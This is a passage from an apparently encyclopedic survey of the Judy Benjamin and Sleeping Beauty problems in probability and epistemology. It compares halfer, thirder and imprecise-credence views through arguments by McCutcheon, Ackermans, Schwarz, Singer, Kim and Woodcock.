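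McCutcheon argues that judging relevance by the wording leads to contradictions. Suppose the officer had instead said that if Judy isn't in Red and Headquarters, she is certainly not in Red and Second Company. By the same intuition, this seems irrelevant to whether she is in Red and Headquarters, so the probability of that cell should stay at 1/4 and that of Blue should rise to 3/4. Yet under suitable reporting rules, the officer would send either message exactly when he has excluded Red and Second Company and nothing else. Douven and Romeijn can reply that their rule applies only when the antecedent really is irrelevant, but then they need more than the wording of the message to tell when it is.

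Eva and colleagues think that Judy should condition in the limiting case. They answered the wedding-party example by saying that Sarah should condition on everything she learns. By the same standard, Judy should condition on the fact that the officer sent this message when he might have sent another. Their defence of conditioning is therefore compatible with Bovens and Ferreira's point, but it doesn't by itself support 1/3 for Red.

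#### McCutcheon's answer between the extremes

McCutcheon thinks that without a fuller story, Judy should average over the ways the message might have come about. "If Romeo seduces Helena, they'll be married" might be a remark about Romeo's honour, in which case a listener should think the seduction less likely. It might also mean that Helena's father is ready to force a marriage with a shotgun, which needn't affect the probability of a seduction. A listener who doesn't know which is meant should settle on a probability in between.

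In the limiting case, this puts Blue between 1/2 and 2/3, and Red between 1/3 and 1/2. McCutcheon's reason is that small cells are usually easier to exclude than large ones, so the probability of a small cell that survives should get a bigger boost. If one poker player holds 98% of the chips at the final table, an equally skilled opponent has a 2% chance of winning. Someone who leaves the room and later learns only that neither player is out should give the opponent more than 2%. Similarly, when headquarters excludes "Red and Second Company" but not "Blue" or "Red and Headquarters", the ratio of the probability of "Blue" to that of "Red and Headquarters" should fall below the 2 to 1 that naive conditioning preserves.

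To estimate the size of the effect, McCutcheon modelled headquarters' changing credences as a random walk, simulated as a poker game. Four players, one for each cell, started with $250 each, and each player's share of the money represented headquarters' credence in that cell. When the Second Company player in Red was out but the Headquarters player was still in, Blue's average share was about 0.664 in games of up to 75,000 hands and 0.653 in games of up to 250,000. Judy's credence in Red would then be about 0.336 or 0.347, slightly above Bovens's 1/3. A simpler model that treats Blue as a single cell gives about 0.583 for Blue and so 0.417 for Red.

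These differences illustrate why McCutcheon doubts that Judy's problem has one correct answer. Judy's credence should depend on how much evidence she expects headquarters to have, which isn't specified in the story. Ordinary conditioning avoids this difficulty when a person always learns which part of a fixed partition she is in and nothing else. Beauty's evidence fits that description if she can treat sleeping through Tuesday as something that might have been happening to her.

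## What does the analogy imply for halfers and thirders?

Judy's puzzle can support either thirders or halfers, depending on the officer's protocol. If he checks a single cell and rules it out, her probability for each of the other three is 1/3, as thirders hold. If he instead picks at random between his messages when she is in Blue, her probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which match the Lewisian halfer's.

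### Borrowing Judy's protocol

The analogy still holds if Judy receives a second message. Suppose the officer then truthfully tells her that she is in a Headquarters area, which corresponds to Beauty learning that it is Monday. If there are 100 soldiers in each cell and the officer chooses at random, both messages reach all 100 soldiers in Red and Headquarters and about 50 of those in Blue and Headquarters, so Judy's credence in Red should rise to 2/3. This result doesn't seem odd, although the same credence in Beauty's case is the main reason people reject Lewis's view.

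A different officer might know which company's area Judy is in but not its colour. If he sends the Headquarters message whenever she is in a Headquarters area, she should become certain that she is in one and give Red probability 1/2. On the corresponding view, Beauty should give Heads probability 1/2 and be sure that it is Monday. Schwarz (2025) calls this view steadfast halfing in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*.

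| When the officer sends the Headquarters message | Red and HQ (Heads and Monday) | Blue and HQ (Tails and Monday) | Blue and Second Company (Tails and Tuesday) | Red (Heads), after learning HQ (Monday) | Matching view of Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever she is outside Red and Second Company | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Thirder |
| Always in Red and HQ, half the time in Blue | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | Lewisian halfer |
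| Whenever she is in a Headquarters area | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Steadfast halfer |

The table has no row for double halfers, who can start from the Lewisian numbers but want to end at 1/2. Judy would end there only if the second report were twice as likely in Blue and Headquarters as in Red and Headquarters, and an officer who always reports the area truthfully has no such bias.

Double halfers also face a problem that Michael Titelbaum raised. Suppose the researchers toss another fair coin on Tuesday, which has no effect on Beauty. If she wakes with credence 1/2 in Heads and Monday, 1/4 in Tails and Monday, and 1/4 in Tails and Tuesday, her credence that today's coin lands Heads should be 1/2 plus half of 1/4, or 5/8. The thirder's numbers give 1/3 plus half of 1/3, or 1/2. Lewisian halfers also get 5/8, but they have already accepted strange credences about fair coins. Joel Pust replied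 that the result isn't a special embarrassment for halfers. Ackermans (2025) disagrees in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, because double halfers must let the known chance of 1/2 settle Beauty's credence about Monday's toss but not about today's.

So a halfer who wants to use the Judy Benjamin analogy for support should be a Lewisian. The analogy would require a choice between messages in Beauty's case. One possibility is the altered experiment in which the researchers wake her only once after Tails, on a random day. In 100 runs of that experiment, there are about 50 Monday wakings after Heads and 25 after Tails, so Lewis's 2/3 is correct. In the real experiment, the researchers wake her on both days after Tails.

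The halfer could put the choice somewhere else, with an assistant who goes through the records of each run, picks one waking at random and writes it up. Someone who reads a write-up should give 1/2 to Heads and Monday and 1/4 to each Tails cell, and should move to 2/3 for Heads on learning that it describes a Monday. But to reason this way, Beauty would have to treat her present waking as if someone had drawn it at random from the wakings in her run, and the story includes no such draw.

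### The missing prior

Halfers have a stronger reply that doesn't depend on a protocol. Every calculation in the table starts with a credence of 1/4 in the excluded cell, which Judy has before the radio message but the original Beauty never has. On this view, Beauty has no such credence to redistribute, so the formula 1/(1 + 2x) doesn't apply to her for any value of x.

Darren Bradley made a related objection in 2003 to Dorr's earlier form of the variation in which Beauty also wakes on Tuesday after Heads. In Dorr's form, she recognizes that case by her returning memory of Monday rather than by an unusual experience. She can therefore learn either that she is in the Heads-and-Tuesday cell or that she isn't, while the original Beauty can learn only that she isn't, because otherwise she is asleep. Bradley concluded that the original Beauty can't condition on not being in that cell.

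Ackermans considers the principle that might lie behind this: conditioning is required only when the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, so that a person must receive exactly one of them. When they don't, one proposed remedy is to condition on "I learn that E" instead of on E. This changes nothing for Beauty, who knows that she learns of her waking exactly when the researchers wake her. Bovens and Ferreira apply a very similar correction to Judy, where it matters a great deal because the Headquarters message can be true without the officer sending it.

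Ackermans adds another example. You don't know which day of June it is and give all 30 days equal credence. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands Heads and the date isn't June 1, you will die instantly five seconds later. Five seconds pass and you are alive. You could never have learned that you had died, yet you should surely now be confident of Tails. Conditioning leaves one Heads case and 30 Tails cases, so Heads gets 1/31, or about 0.03. A rule that moved the credence from the 29 eliminated Heads cases to Heads on June 1 would keep Heads at 1/2.

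Ackermans identifies that as a consequence of the Halfer Rule, which some double halfers accept. Conitzer (2015) notes in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that halfers disagree about how to extend their position to other cases and don't always offer a full generalisation, though this rule is a notable exception. The June case counts against the rule. But the case answers only Bradley's objection. Before the five seconds were up, you had a credence in each of the 60 combinations of date and coin result, and a halfer will say that Beauty had nothing comparable.

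### Beauty's dream

Ackermans's main argument, from 2026, is meant to give her that missing credence without changing the waking schedule. However the coin lands, Beauty has a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday morning. During the dream, she knows that she is dreaming and can reason. The researchers then wake her or leave her asleep as usual.

While dreaming, Beauty should give Heads a credence of 1/2. Lewis held that waking brings no evidence relevant to the coin. She has the same evidence while dreaming as when awake, except for the fact that the researchers have woken her, so by Lewis's standard it gives her no reason to change her Sunday credence. She also can't tell which day it is, so she gives some credence to Heads and Tuesday. Her credence in Heads and Monday, a, must therefore be below 1/2.

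Then she wakes, which excludes Heads and Tuesday. Conditioning gives

P(Heads) = a/(a + 1/2),

which is below 1/2 whenever a is. If a is 0.4, for instance, the result is about 0.44. Lewisian halfers can't easily object to conditioning here, since they use it themselves when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

To get exactly 1/3, Ackermans must also assume that the dreaming Beauty finds Monday and Tuesday equally likely and that she treats the day and the coin as independent. Then a is 1/4. For the first assumption, Ackermans appeals to symmetry and to Elga's restricted principle of indifference, which requires a person to give equal credence to positions in the same possible world that they can't tell apart. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga's 2004 case for this principle relies on the same kind of mistake as staying with the first door in Monty Hall. If so, the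 first assumption depends more heavily on the symmetry argument. The weaker conclusion, that Heads gets less than 1/2, doesn't depend on the principle.

The dreaming Beauty is a much better match for Judy than the original Beauty. She has four live cells and loses one on a known schedule. Unlike Dorr's Beauty, she still can't learn that she is in the excluded cell, so Bradley's contrast between the cases disappears.

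A halfer can say that the dreaming Beauty should be certain that it is Monday, but that is steadfast halfing and gives up Lewis's 2/3. Otherwise the halfer has to say that the original Beauty doesn't dream and that this matters. The usual descriptions don't exclude dreams; Ackermans knows of only one author, Horgan, who calls her sleep dreamless. More importantly, the dream gives her no evidence about the coin, since she has it after either result. If two people with the same relevant evidence should have the same credences, then the dreamless Beauty should also give Heads less than 1/2. She could also work out what she would have believed if she had dreamt. The halfer's best reply is to deny that evidence alone determines what her credences should be, as Schwarz does.

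### Schwarz's defence of 1/2

Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports Heads to degree 1/3. But he thinks a rational person's credences also depend on her earlier ones. He asks which way of updating Beauty should prefer on Sunday, given that she may lose information, and judges each by the expected accuracy of the credences it would produce.

Let p be the credence in Heads that Beauty will have whenever she wakes, and let its error be (1 − p)² if the coin landed Heads and p² if it landed Tails. On Sunday she gives each result a probability of 1/2, and she knows that she will hold p once after Heads and twice after Tails. If she adds the two Tails errors, her expected error is ½(1 − p)² + p², which is smallest at p = 1/3, the thirder answer. If she averages them, it is ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is smallest at p = 1/2, the halfer answer.

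Schwarz favours averaging. Applied to all three cells, averaging gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same credences as someone reading the assistant's write-up would have, but it needs no assistant. He argues for it with the case of Fred. Tonight a machine will scan and destroy Fred, then rebuild him on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands Tails, the machine will also build a second copy on another moon, Tuesday. If we added up accuracy instead, Fred would wake with a credence of 2/3 in Tails, although nothing unexpected has happened. By the same reasoning, anyone undecided about a theory on which people constantly split into copies should grow more confident in it just by waiting. Schwarz finds this wrong, and it is hard to disagree, though a committed thirder might say that Fred's case differs from Beauty's. Schwarz himself notes that after Heads there is no Fred on Tuesday at all, while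 Beauty is there and asleep.

When Beauty then learns that it is Monday, the same standard tells her to raise Heads to 2/3. Schwarz accepts this. He also applies his method to a Beauty who hears about the experiment only after waking, and again gets Lewisian halfing, so telling her late doesn't by itself help the thirder. (His Beauty is confident that it is Monday until she hears about the experiment, whereas Bovens's is unsure of the day from the start.)

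If Schwarz is right, arguments by analogy can fail even when the evidence matches perfectly. In the variation where Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, he recommends 1/3, because she will hold her new credences twice after either result. In the original he recommends 1/2. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a blog post about the same argument, Schwarz traces the dispute to whether there are genuine norms on how beliefs should develop over time. If there are, halfing is the most plausible answer, and if not, thirding follows.

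Schwarz also turns a familiar betting argument against thirders. On Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that pays $8 on Heads and costs $7 on Tails. On Monday, with a credence of 1/3 in Heads, she accepts one that costs $9 on Heads and pays $6 on Tails. She loses $1 either way. She might infer from the Monday offer what day it is, so Schwarz gives a version in which she can accept at every waking and the bet takes effect only if she always does. A thirder finds this worthwhile if she is at least 3/4 confident, given Tails, that she accepts at the other waking too. Schwarz concedes that bettors can exploit halfers as well, which he attributes to Beauty's unfortunate situation.

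#### Ackermans's criticism

Ackermans points out that Schwarz's Beauty loses her memory of Monday only if the coin lands Tails. In Lewis's version the researchers erase it either way, and in Elga's they erase every waking. These differences change the answer, though they ought not to. Schwarz averages over all the later moments at which Beauty's next credences come directly from her Sunday choice. If she forgets Monday even after Heads, Wednesday is one of those moments, so Heads and Monday gets only half of the 1/2 that belongs to Heads. In Lewis's version, her three possible wakings then have weights of 1/4 each, so her credence in Heads is 1/3. In Elga's version, the 1/2 that belongs to Tails is split among three moments, so the weights are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/6, and her credence in Heads is 3/7.

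In a more extreme case, the researchers wake Beauty on a million days after Tails and erase her memory each time, but from the third day on they immediately tell her the date. On Monday and Tuesday, her situation is the same as in the original puzzle. But each of those two Tails wakings now has a weight of 1/2,000,000, compared with 1/2 for Heads, so her credence in Heads should be about 0.999998, which can't be right.

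Ackermans suggests repairing Schwarz's account by averaging only over moments that Beauty can't tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all three versions and in the million-day case. It also gives the Lewisian an answer to the dream argument. A Beauty who dreams has two indistinguishable dreams whichever way the coin lands, so she should give each of the four cells 1/4 and reach 1/3 on waking, while a Beauty who doesn't dream should stay at 1/2.

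The repair runs into a problem if the researchers will tell Beauty a little later that it is Monday. If she cares about accuracy, she should also care about the accuracy of her credences after they tell her. Giving both stages equal weight and using a squared-error score, Ackermans finds that the best waking credences are about 0.42 for Heads and Monday, 0.33 for Tails and Monday and 0.24 for Tails and Tuesday, which matches neither the halfer nor the thirder answer. The exact figures depend on the score and the weights, and matter less than the shift in the best credence in Heads away from 1/2. Adding up accuracy avoids this problem and gives 1/3 whether Beauty looks one stage ahead or two.

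The dispute has therefore moved from the fourth cell to whether Beauty should fully count her errors at both Tails wakings. The comparison with Judy can't settle this, because no soldier in Judy's story hears the message twice.

### An interval instead of a number

In 2014, Daniel Singer drew a different lesson from Bovens's modified puzzle, arguing that Beauty's evidence is too incomplete to support any precise credence in Heads. He argued that she should have an imprecise credence, represented by a set of credence functions whose values for Heads fill the interval from 0 to 1/2. He defended this first for the modified puzzle and then extended it to the original by analogy.

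The interval follows from the formula m/(1 + m) for her credence in Heads, where m is her credence in Monday before she learns the schedule. If her evidence favours no value of m, and she lets m range from 0 to 1, her credence in Heads ranges from 0 to 1/2.

Namjoong Kim replied in 2021 that this leaves out what Beauty thought about the schedule before she learned it. Singer treats the Heads half of the schedule as equivalent to "it isn't Heads and Tuesday". But Beauty might have thought that the researchers would wake her on both days after Heads. If so, it could be Monday with the coin on Heads, and the Heads half of the schedule would be false even though "it isn't Heads and Tuesday" is true. The Tails half also matters, because it excludes Tails with a single waking.

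On Kim's analysis, the two halves together leave Beauty with two possibilities, Heads with one waking (on Monday) and Tails with two wakings. Her credence in Heads depends on the ratio between her earlier credences in these two possibilities. Equal credences give 1/2. If her credence in the second was twice her credence in the first, the result is 1/3. If her credence in the first was four times her credence in the second, the result is 4/5, which is outside Singer's interval.

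The modified puzzle doesn't specify this ratio. Kim argues that once we add the missing details, either Beauty no longer has to adopt the interval, or the puzzle is no longer analogous to the original, in which she has known the schedule since Sunday.

### Are Sleeping Beauty and Monty Hall the same problem?

Woodcock (2025) holds in *Let's Make a Deal* that Sleeping Beauty and Monty Hall are the same paradox in different words, and that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3. This seems at first to conflict with Bovens and Ferreira, who use Monty Hall to distinguish between puzzles.

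Woodcock's argument is a game that is meant to simulate both. A fair die determines how a car and two goats, called Monday Goat and Tuesday Goat, are placed behind doors A, B and C. The contestant can't tell the goats apart. If her first choice hides the car, the host always reveals Monday Goat. Suppose she picks A and he opens B to show a goat. Four rolls put a goat behind B:

| Die roll | Behind A | Behind B | Corresponding cell |
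|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car | Monday Goat | Tails and Monday |
| 2 | Car | Tuesday Goat | Heads and Tuesday |
| 5 | Monday Goat | Tuesday Goat | Tails and Tuesday |
| 6 | Tuesday Goat | Monday Goat | Heads and Monday |

The host's rule excludes a roll of 2, because he would then have opened C. The other three rolls are equally likely and only one of them is even, so the contestant's credence in an even roll, which corresponds to Heads, should be 1/3. Her credence that she first picked the car is also 1/3, but that is a different event, a roll of 1.

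The game uses Bovens's grid again, with four equally likely cells, one of which disappears, so the disputed prior is built into it. It also makes the two Tails cells separate rolls of the die, whereas Beauty goes through both after a single toss. Woodcock considers the objection that Beauty answers more than once and that Tuesday follows Monday, and replies that she has no sense of the order of her wakings. This reply addresses the order of the wakings but not their number, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about.

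Woodcock accepts that double halfers are right to give Heads a probability of 1/2 conditional on Monday, but only for an outside observer who doesn't know whether Beauty is awake. Woodcock thinks this probability is irrelevant to Beauty because she can never be in that position. That conclusion seems hasty, since in many versions of the puzzle the researchers tell her that it is Monday, and in the game a contestant who recognised Monday Goat would also give an even roll a probability of 1/2.

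Woodcock doesn't really conflict with Bovens and Ferreira. They distinguish Judy's case from Beauty's, and Woodcock doesn't discuss Judy. Woodcock's contestant also follows their advice about protocols when she uses the host's rule to exclude a roll of 2.
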